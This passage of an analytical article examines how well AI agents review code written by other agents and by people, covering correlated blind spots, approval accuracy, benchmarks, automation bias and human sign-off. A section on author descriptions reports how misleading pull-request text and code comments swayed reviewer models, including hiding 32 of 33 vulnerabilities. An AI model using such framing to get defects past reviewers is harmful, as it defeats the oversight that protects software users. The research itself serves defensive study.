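Even so, the test set is poorly suited to finding blind spots because it contains only problems that an earlier review model had already reported. It excludes any bug that Codex wrote and every OpenAI reviewer missed, which is the kind that same-model review might let through. If such bugs are more common in Codex's code, the true gap is larger than the charts show. The test also gives no credit for new problems the reviewer finds, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge.

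They nevertheless judged the reviewer "similarly effective" on both kinds of code, and concluded that its oversight was not meaningfully weaker. They based this on how developers responded to its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

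The gap of seven percentage points is small and could have several causes. For example, a developer may abandon an agent's pull request instead of fixing it. But these figures measure whether the comments are useful, not how many bugs the reviewer misses. If the reviewer missed half the bugs in Codex's code and described the other half well, developers would still act on its comments. OpenAI also gives no figure for human-written pull requests to compare with the 36%.

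The data therefore support the conclusion that OpenAI's reviewer finds real problems in code from its own model, but not that it is as likely to find a problem there as in a person's code. The test on known problems suggests that it is less likely to.

### A fresh session

The easiest remedy, a fresh session of the same model, can catch a mistake that arose from the author's reasoning in the original session. It doesn't help if the model has learned something false, because the new session starts with the same error. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, two sessions are like two programmers drawn from the same population, though probably more alike. This similarity would help explain why GitHub saw diminishing returns from repeated runs of one reviewer.

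In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) studied two months of reviews at one software team. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote some of the code, and a fresh Opus session reviewed it without seeing how it was written. In two of the reviews, the Opus reviewer missed defects that other companies' models caught. But it alone found six confirmed defects, including some that Stone considers the most consequential. Stone concludes that the direction of any bias is unknown. A Claude model also helped draft the list of confirmed defects, which might have favoured the Opus reviewer.

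### A different vendor's model

Stone argues mainly for using models from several companies. The study covers 18 reviews with 154 confirmed defects, and two to four models examined each piece of work. It used eight model versions from five companies. No model found more than 64% of the confirmed defects in the work it reviewed, and 87 of the defects (56.5%) were each found by only one model.

These results show that a single review misses defects, but they don't show that the second review has to come from another company's model. The team never ran the same model twice on identical code. Models vary from run to run, so a second review by the same model might also have found many new defects. Stone acknowledges that the data can't be used to test this, but recommends using different companies' models over repeated reviews by the same model.

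Stone's estimate of the benefit is also unreliable. Stone reports that one company's models cover 33.6% of the defects on average and two companies' models cover 57.1%. But this calculation counts a defect as missed even if the company's model was never given the code. For example, Google's Gemini found 6 of the 39 defects in the work it reviewed, but the calculation treats this as 6 out of 154. Part of the apparent gain from adding a second company therefore comes from reviewing more of the work.

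GitHub's benchmark is a fairer comparison because it held the cost constant. Mixing two companies' models caught about five percentage points more of the critical bugs, or an eighth of those that the best single-model setup missed. That gain is useful but far smaller than two unrelated reviewers would achieve. Ron and colleagues' results also suggest a modest benefit, since programs from different agents failed identically only somewhat less often than programs from the same agent.

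A different model can be worth using even if it is a weaker reviewer. If the author misses defects with probability *p*, the reviewer misses them with probability *q*, and their misses have correlation *r*, the chance that both miss a defect is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). Suppose the author and a same-model reviewer each miss 20% of defects, with a correlation of 0.5. The reviewer then misses 60% of what the author overlooked. Another company's model misses 30% of defects, but its correlation with the author is only 0.2, so it misses about 48% of what the author overlooked and is the better second reader. If its correlation were 0.4, it would miss about 67% and be the worse choice.

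A team can't look up these correlations, but it can estimate them by planting defects typical of its authoring agent and recording which ones each reviewer finds. It would need to repeat the test when models change. Kim and Goel and their colleagues found that the best models' errors are converging. If that continues, switching to another leading vendor will help less over time.

### Checks from outside the change

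Tests and real data can reveal mistakes that every model shares, because the result of running a program doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes. In the railway experiment, replacing a second reader with a tester cut the share of faults remaining from 24.4% to 18.9%. In the same paper, Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that if two methods are equally good when used twice, using each once is better than using either twice.

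Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. They did not report whether this narrowed the gap between human-written code and Codex's code, which would have shown whether running code helps with shared blind spots in particular.

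More tests help only if they reach the mistake. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the programs that shared a set of 419 failing inputs had all passed 200 random tests. Only those 419 inputs in a million failed, so 200 random tests had about an 8% chance of including one. A single test with three points in a flat triangle, such as the one above, could have exposed the circle mistake.

As with the tax fix, the test's expected answer has to come from outside the author's reasoning. A person could draw the three points and see that they fit inside the smaller circle. If an agent instead calculates the expected answer as the circle through all three points, that answer will be wrong and the faulty program will pass the test.

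## How accurate AI review is on real code

Sharing the author's errors is only one reason a reviewing agent misses defects. Published figures for the share of known defects that agents find range from 8% to nearly 80%. Other widely quoted figures count the comments that developers accept or the pull requests that merge, which doesn't measure the share of defects found.

Developers can ignore an agent's correct comments, and they can welcome most of the comments from an agent that misses nearly every bug. The rates at which developers act on or welcome comments don't measure the share of the agent's approvals that were correct, which matters most once its approval counts toward sign-off.

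### Precision, recall and approvals

Precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that are right, and recall is the share of the real defects that the reviewer finds. A reviewer who raises only one objection to code with many defects, and is right, has perfect precision but very low recall.

Suppose a reviewing agent must approve or stop each of 1,000 changes, and 100 of them have a serious defect. The agent stops 60 of the defective changes, so its recall is 60%. It also stops 90 of the 900 sound changes (10%). That makes 150 stopped changes, of which 60 are defective, so its precision is 40%. It approves the other 850, and 40 of those (4.7%) are defective.

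That means 95% of its approvals are right, which sounds better than it is. Approving all 1,000 changes unread would have been right 90% of the time. The result also depends heavily on how many changes are defective in the first place:

| Defective changes per 1,000 | Changes approved | Defective changes approved | Share of approvals that are defective | Share of stopped changes that are defective |
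|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 895 | 4 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 100 | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 40% |
| 300 | 750 | 120 | 16% | 72% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. In the first row, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.6% of its agent's approvals were right, although approving every change would be right 99% of the time. The agent would be wrong in 94% of the cases where it stopped a change, and developers would probably learn to override it. The accuracy of an agent's approvals therefore means little without the defect rate of the changes it reviewed.

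### What developers do with the comments

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined replies to CodeRabbit's comments in 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Of 31,073 comments, developers accepted 36.4%, raised 7.3% with a colleague and rejected 56.3%.

In 42% of rejections, the comment was correct, but the developer had chosen the weaker code on purpose or preferred it. One developer, asked to add error handling to a new function, replied that the prototype didn't need any yet. The other 58% of rejected comments were invalid, mostly because the problem did not exist. For example, CodeRabbit warned that a program might keep loading pages forever, and the developer explained that the server decides whether there is another page. By the developers' account, about a third of all 31,073 comments were invalid.

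That share may not hold for all of CodeRabbit's comments. Lin and colleagues kept only the 9% of its 332,693 comments in these projects that received a reply. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can just fix the code. But developers also ignore useless comments, so the true rejection rate could be higher or lower.

The labelling probably inflated the number of rejections. GPT-5.1 classified all but 297 of the replies, under instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless it accepted the suggestion or called in another person. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question would have counted as rejecting the comment. The results are also more than a year old, and acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month during the study.

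*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes suggested by human reviewers and 16.6% of those suggested by agents.

Part of this gap comes from how people and agents use such suggestions. Agents offered replacement code in 57% of the conversations they started, and people in 21%. People may offer it only when they are sure of the fix, which would raise their adoption rate even if their judgement were no better than the agents'. An author may also need the human reviewer's approval to merge, which is a reason to accept a suggestion regardless of its merits.

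Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code had moved closer to the suggested code. They examined 383 of the agents' suggestions that were not adopted. The suggested code was incorrect in 29% of them, but in another 24% the developer had fixed the problem differently. The 16.6% adoption rate therefore understates how often agents pointed out a real problem.

The study also provides almost no evidence on agents reviewing other agents' work. Only 928 of the conversations began with an agent commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of those the same agent had written the code. Some of the "human" comments may have come from AI tools, because the study identified reviewers by account.

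How often developers act on an agent's comments also depends on how readily it posts them. OpenAI's reviewer doesn't post comments when its confidence is low, which probably helps explain why about half of its comments led to a change.

### Why merge rates are a poor measure

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agent-written pull requests merged after different kinds of review. The merge rate was 45.2% for the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on and 68.4% for the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The paper concludes that agents should not replace human reviewers.

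The comparison doesn't establish that this is good advice, though it may be. A reviewer who catches serious defects will lower the merge rate, so a low rate could be a sign of careful review. The two groups of pull requests also differed from the start, because nobody assigned reviewers at random. People usually comment on pull requests that already interest them, and a pull request that no person opens may never be merged, whatever the agent wrote.

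The automated reviewers included GitHub's security scanning service, which is not an AI agent in the usual sense. It commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests in the automated group that closed without merging.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the failures to noisy comments. Using keywords and manual checks, they found that in 60% of those 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. But they did not analyse comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

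Pull requests also close for reasons unrelated to the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected agent-written pull requests for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and found that the agent had clearly failed in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

### Tests on known bugs

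A benchmark avoids some of these problems by giving agents code changes with known defects, but its results are only as good as its list of correct answers. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses the comments that human engineers wrote on 350 pull requests as the answer list, so an agent gets no credit for finding a real bug the engineers missed.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Half of its 1,000 public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge. The other half contain a bug that got past review, which the researchers traced from its later fix to the pull request that introduced it. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and possible to find in review.

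The agent gets the repository, the change and its description, with no hint that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models then vote on whether any of the top five describes the known bug.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its reviews cost about $3 each. It averaged 71.9% across both kinds of bug, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Newer models may do better.

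The 64.2% is the more useful figure for a team that wants to add an agent to human review, because human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. The paper also reports that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, but that figure only reflects the even split between the two kinds of task. Its estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% relies on the same 50%.

Yang, He and colleagues also tested agents on 800 tasks from two private code bases at a large company, where the agents performed up to 25.5% worse than on public projects. In the private code, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this difference accounted for only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen the public projects during training, perhaps including the fixes. A company with a large private code base should therefore expect worse results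 than those reported for public projects.

Across six leading models, agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. They missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files.

Unlike Stone's data, CRBugBench also allows a comparison between repeated reviews by one model and reviews by different models. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined by another agent, found 68.0% of the bugs people had caught and 53.6% of those they had missed. Three reviews drawn from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 66.8% and 52.8%. Mixing models did not help here, although GitHub saw a modest benefit on its own benchmark.

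### Useful comments from a reviewer that misses most bugs

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. The best systems tested found only about a third of the known defects in 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, and the simpler of the two set-ups made a single model call on the changed lines. CRBugBench's agents were newer and could explore the whole repository, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

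The study is more valuable because it measured both the usefulness of comments and the share of known defects found. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful, meaning that they either identified the known defect or made another valid suggestion.

Developers might be happy with such a reviewer, but its approval would be very weak evidence that a change is sound. In the example with 100 defective changes in 1,000, suppose it stopped 8 of the defective changes and none of the sound ones. Then 9.3% of the changes it approved would be defective, compared with 10% if there were no review.

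Whether a comment is useful is also partly a matter of opinion. The three language models that judged the comments agreed on which systems did better but gave them different scores. When three expert developers labelled 60 of the comments, agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Benchmarks built from past fixes leave out bugs that nobody has noticed, and they give little or no credit for finding a real bug they don't list. There may be many such bugs, because *PROBE* (2026) reports that coding agents find different bugs from those that maintainers fix. For the same reason, CRBugBench can't measure precision. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them matched the known bug.

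### Missed security defects

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes to large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of these changes had introduced a vulnerability, and a few were failed attempts to fix one.

To confirm most of the cases, the researchers replayed an attack on three versions of the code. It had to fail before the change, succeed after it and fail again once the repair was in place. People decided the 48 cases that automatic checks could not settle. An agent got credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability:

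| Model | Found the vulnerability | Reported only other problems | Reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 202 | 49 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 66 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 63 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 148 | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 147 | 76 | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 126 | 53 |

The small differences among the top four could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, but replacing the earlier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had changed Opus 5.5's own results on only seven tasks.

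All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, far more than unrelated errors would produce. On average, they found nearly three quarters of the memory-safety flaws, where a program misuses memory, but only about half of the logic errors.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but described the wrong fault. In one change to curl, a tool for transferring data, the program could keep using memory after releasing it. Four agents instead reported that the program never released the memory.

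A wrong diagnosis can still help if it delays the merge and leads someone to look closely at the file. But the author may show that the reported fault doesn't exist and then merge the change with the real fault still in it.

In this data, an empty report is the closest equivalent to an approval. A team that approved every change on which the agent reported nothing would have let through 6 of the 265 vulnerable changes with Claude Opus 5.5 and 41 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding vulnerabilities, the number of empty reports rose to 72 and vulnerabilities found fell from 148 to 126, so a specialized security tool is not automatically a safer approver. Anthropic's equivalent tool raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the cost.

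Approving a change only when the agent reports no problems would also have a drawback, because the agents tested would probably block most changes, whether or not they were safe. The researchers had each agent review a version of the change with the vulnerability repaired. Claude Opus 5.5 reported only 13% fewer problems on average, and Grok 4.6 only 4% fewer. Some of the remaining findings may have been real, since the repair removed only one known flaw.

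### Whether the author's description sways the reviewer

A reviewer needs a pull request's description to judge whether the code does what its author intended, but the description can also lead the reviewer to accept a claim without checking it. Yang, He and colleagues saw this in a few cases. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

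Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested the effect of such context by giving eight models identical code with different accompanying text. Some versions described the code's author as a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others changed the wording of the task or added an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable".

All eight models were susceptible. On average, the wording of the task shifted results most, by 33.2% on the study's measure, compared with 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Reassuring text made most models less suspicious, though some reacted the opposite way to the author's reputation or the earlier verdict.

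The text did not make the models better at telling safe code from vulnerable code. Alarming text led them to catch more vulnerabilities, but also to raise about as many additional false alarms. They often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

Reassuring text would have the reverse effect on the agent in the first example. If its recall fell from 60% to 40% and its rate of wrongly stopping sound changes fell from 10% to 5%, it would approve 915 changes, of which 60 (6.6%) would be defective. Developers might prefer the agent this way because it would hold up fewer sound changes.

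The models in this experiment saw isolated pieces of code and had to explain their verdicts in ten words or fewer. An agent that can explore a repository and run tests has more opportunity to check a claim. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes other studies, whose results conflict. Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from review systems by repeatedly refining the text around a pull request. Thornton, however, found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples.

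According to the same summary, hiding comments that the model could not verify worked better as a defence than telling the model to distrust them. A team could adapt this by having the agent review the code first without the description, then with it to check that the change does what the author intended. Reviewing the code without the description matters more when an agent writes both, because any misunderstanding is likely to appear in both.

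### Whether approvals are right

None of these studies measured how often an agent's approvals were right. In the data from Chowdhury and colleagues, agents working without people left only comments and never approved anything. CRBugBench contains no changes known to be sound, so it can't be used to measure how often an agent would wrongly block one. The repaired changes in the security benchmark can't be used for this either, because they may contain other flaws.

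An agent that approves changes based on its findings also needs a rule for which findings block a change. If any finding blocked a change, Claude Opus 5 would have approved very few of the changes in CRBugBench. If only its top finding counted, it would have caught 48.3% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 36.2% of those they had missed, compared with 79.6% and 64.2% when all its findings counted. The same agent could therefore approve very different changes for two teams with different rules.

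A company can measure how accurate its own agent's approvals are by having people closely examine a random sample of the changes it approved. If they examine 300 and find no serious defect, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved changes have one, provided the examiners would have noticed such defects. It should also examine a sample of the changes the agent stopped, because a low defect rate among approvals could mean either that the agent separates good changes from bad ones or that nearly all the changes were sound before review. Revert rates are easier to collect, but they include only the defects that somebody noticed and dealt with by undoing the change.

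## What a human approval adds when agents write and review

Many companies keep a person as the last approver even when agents have written and reviewed the change. What that person adds depends partly on whether they have time to examine the change, and agents can leave reviewers with much less time for each one.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

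Because developers started using AI tools at different times, He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so they can't tell how much of it came from AI.

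The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew by only half. The load per reviewer doubled, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mostly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
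| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

Nearly all of the human review that was lost had included written comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers who approve twice as much and comment no more have probably not read twice as much, although a silent approval can follow careful reading and a comment can be trivial.

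These figures describe the whole company and have no comparison group. Automated review reached all developers around the time of the announcement, so He and colleagues can't separate the effect of AI on review from the effects of other changes at the company.

Public projects show a different trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 84% without recorded human participation, partly because they also counted pull requests that never merged.

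The comparison also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

People who run many agents at once may have their work reviewed least. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organizations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For operators of agent fleets, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

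### What a steady revert rate shows

At the company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of changes, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they acknowledge that it can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

When a company merges more pull requests, the number of reverts grows even if their share stays the same. If 2% of its merged pull requests are reverts, the company undoes 20 changes a month when it merges 1,000 and 62 when it merges 3,100. Customers who run into the faults will care more about the number of reverts than their share.

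Weaker review can also keep the revert rate down, because people who read less code notice fewer of its defects. Agents can write a fix in minutes, so developers may now fix changes they would once have reverted. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. Part of this difference may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, since He and colleagues used titles to sort pull requests by type.

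They also checked whether developers were repairing their own AI-written changes. In the week after such a change merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that the developer was busier, not necessarily that the change had more bugs. The check can't connect a fix to the code it repairs, and it misses fixes by other people.

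Another possible explanation is that human review had prevented few reverts, so the company could do less of it with little effect on the revert rate. Automated review may instead have caught the problems people would have caught, or newer models may have written better code. The revert rate isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Confident reviewers who miss defects

Even with enough time, a person may not notice what an agent got wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automated checks in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks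 covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in only 35 did a check aimed at the task's requirements produce evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, participants had this evidence but didn't realize what it meant. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

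The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28%, but their confidence barely changed.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand with 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." People may therefore give the least scrutiny to an agent that is usually right.

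The participants had asked for the code themselves, so they were more like developers checking an agent's work before opening a pull request than independent reviewers. The researchers also planted the defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The 39% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many defects professional reviewers catch. More importantly, participants' confidence gave little indication of whether they had missed a defect, so asking reviewers whether they are sure will not identify the bad approvals.

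In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though most developers have probably done the same with colleagues' code.

### How an agent's review steers a person's

Spinellis (2026) explains in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out.

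The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of the first kind, a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. Objecting in code review also takes extra effort, since a reviewer can approve with a click but has to explain an objection and perhaps argue about it.

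The best evidence for the second kind comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 issues, including logic bugs and misleading documentation, in Java and Python versions of six small programs. The code was reviewed by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. They worked unaided in a third of the reviews. In another third, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit. In the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers passed off as an automated review.

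GPT-4's review found 42% of the planted issues, and developers who started from it kept 89% of its findings on average. They ended up with a median of 50% of the issues, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had searched as well as developers did alone, and their misses had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have reached about 71%.

Some of the shortfall may have arisen because GPT-4 and the developers found the same easy issues. But GPT-4's review also seems to have influenced where developers looked. Developers without it commented on 484 different lines in total, while those with it commented on 371, mostly near the places it had marked. The reviews by developers who had GPT-4's review were longer and listed more problems, but the extra problems were mostly minor.

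Developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it and so usually reported every planted issue. They saved no time, because they still had to check each item against the code. Current agents would give reviewers a much better list than GPT-4 did, but reviewers may also trust it more and look less for issues it missed.

A person who checks only an agent's findings can discard false alarms but can't catch a defect the agent didn't report. If the agent reports nothing, the person has nothing to check. One Bashi AI engineer described an approval as meaning that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, and a review limited to those findings would fit that description.

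In the earlier example, the agent approved 850 of 1,000 changes, including 40 with a serious defect. If a person confirms all 850 approvals, the same 40 defective changes go through with human approval. If the person instead looks for defects independently and stops 15 of the 40 without stopping any sound changes, the defective share of approved changes falls from 4.7% to 3.0%.

### What reviewers ask for

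Reviewers often say that agent-written code shifts work from the author to them. An author can produce a change in minutes, and the reviewer then has to work out its purpose and whether it is correct. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Among respondents, 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

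Most respondents wanted the author to do more of the work before review, but did not reject AI-written changes outright. One reviewer wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output." In 60% of the substantive answers about how communication had changed, respondents mentioned asking for proof that the code works, such as tests, logs or a manual run. In 38%, they mentioned missing intent or context. Before starting a review, 42% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 65% would postpone or skip a pull request with a vague AI-generated description.

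Respondents also set a higher bar for AI-written changes even when the automated tests had passed. For a change meant to reorganize code without altering its behaviour, 52% would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 20% would probably accept an AI-written one. Rahman and colleagues treat this gap as an upper bound because the survey always asked about human-written changes first and worded the second question slightly differently.

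*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), by the same team and apparently based on the same survey, covers the decision to approve. For AI-written changes, 55% of respondents considered reasoning through the critical cases themselves to be sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human-written changes. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one.

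Reviewers may not apply these standards in practice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarizes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers code revisions labeled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Their ratings changed with the author's stated seniority but not with disclosure of AI use.

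These experiments don't refute the survey, because a short piece of code with a label only weakly resembles a large, unexplained pull request. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. Some of the caution reported in the survey may therefore be real, but a company shouldn't rely on it without checking.

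Practitioners also disagree about whether people should review at all. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort the arguments in 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. Some writers see human review as the new bottleneck in delivery. Others would hand it to agents, and a third group fears that developers will stop understanding their own code. From these arguments, the researchers theorize that AI's effect on review depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes review. They present this as hypotheses to test, since the blog and Reddit writers include vendors and enthusiastic early adopters.

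### The case against reading every line

There is a good argument against having a person read every line. The best agent on CRBugBench found most of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. A person who rereads the same lines afterwards repeats work that the agent does easily. Dissanayake and colleagues also reject constant vigilance as a goal, because exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

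People can contribute knowledge that the repository doesn't contain. In the tax example, someone who hadn't read the code could have exposed the rounding error by asking the accountants one question. Anyone who has worked in billing knows that a refund should cancel an equal charge, and can test whether it does. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 26 of the 28 repairs followed a check aimed at a particular requirement, which suggests that a reviewer who knows what to test is more useful than one who reads everything with equal care.

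Taking responsibility doesn't require reading every line either. An executive who certifies a company's accounts hasn't examined each invoice, but relies on controls they must be able to defend. Some reviewers already divide the work this way. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 9% of those who described new practices used AI tools to help with review, in some cases before a person looked, so that people could concentrate on design and risk.

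It is hard to find the decisions that need a person's knowledge. A reviewer who knows how the accountants round still has to discover that the change affects rounding. Spinellis points out that developers who write code have to understand the system or they get stuck. A reviewer, however, can approve a change that passed its checks while mistakenly believing they understand it.

An agent's own summary may not help reviewers. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project in which AI-written summaries of agent sessions shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions, though the team could instruct it to preserve the critical ones. Reviewers who don't read every line of code could instead start with the expected results in the tests, where a wrong assumption about rounding or refunds is easier to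 spot.

### When an approval carries information

An approval is evidence that a change is sound only if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve a defective one. A reviewer who approves everything provides no such evidence. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because nearly all the changes may have been sound. A company can test whether a reviewer catches defects by planting some, as it might to compare reviewing agents, and removing them before anything merges.

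The reviewer must also be someone other than the person who directed the agent. NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. The project in *Bridging the Gap* applies this rule by treating whoever directs an agent as the author of everything the agent writes. GitHub's rule for changes that people request from Copilot follows the same principle. By this definition, the 40.1% of agent-written pull requests that only the agent's operator examined received no independent review.

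Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the agent's findings only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, so that the agent doesn't steer the reviewer. In their experiment, giving reviewers even the complete list of issues saved no time, which may ease companies' concerns that withholding the findings makes reviews take longer.

The time between opening and merging can show that some approvals did not involve a careful review by a second person. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, examined the same 33,596 agent-written pull requests as Duma and colleagues. For those from OpenAI's Codex, the median time from opening to merging or closing was 0.02 hours, or little more than a minute. The developer may have read the code beforehand, but a second person could hardly have examined it in that time.

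A reviewer can make an approval more informative by recording what they checked. Unlike "LGTM", a note such as "Tried a charge with an equal refund, balance was zero" lets a later reader judge whether the check could have exposed a particular fault. The note, like the approval, has to come from an account that no agent can use.

Few companies can give every change this much attention. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. An auditor would learn more from a record that no person reviewed a change than from an approval without comments, which may also mean that nobody reviewed it.

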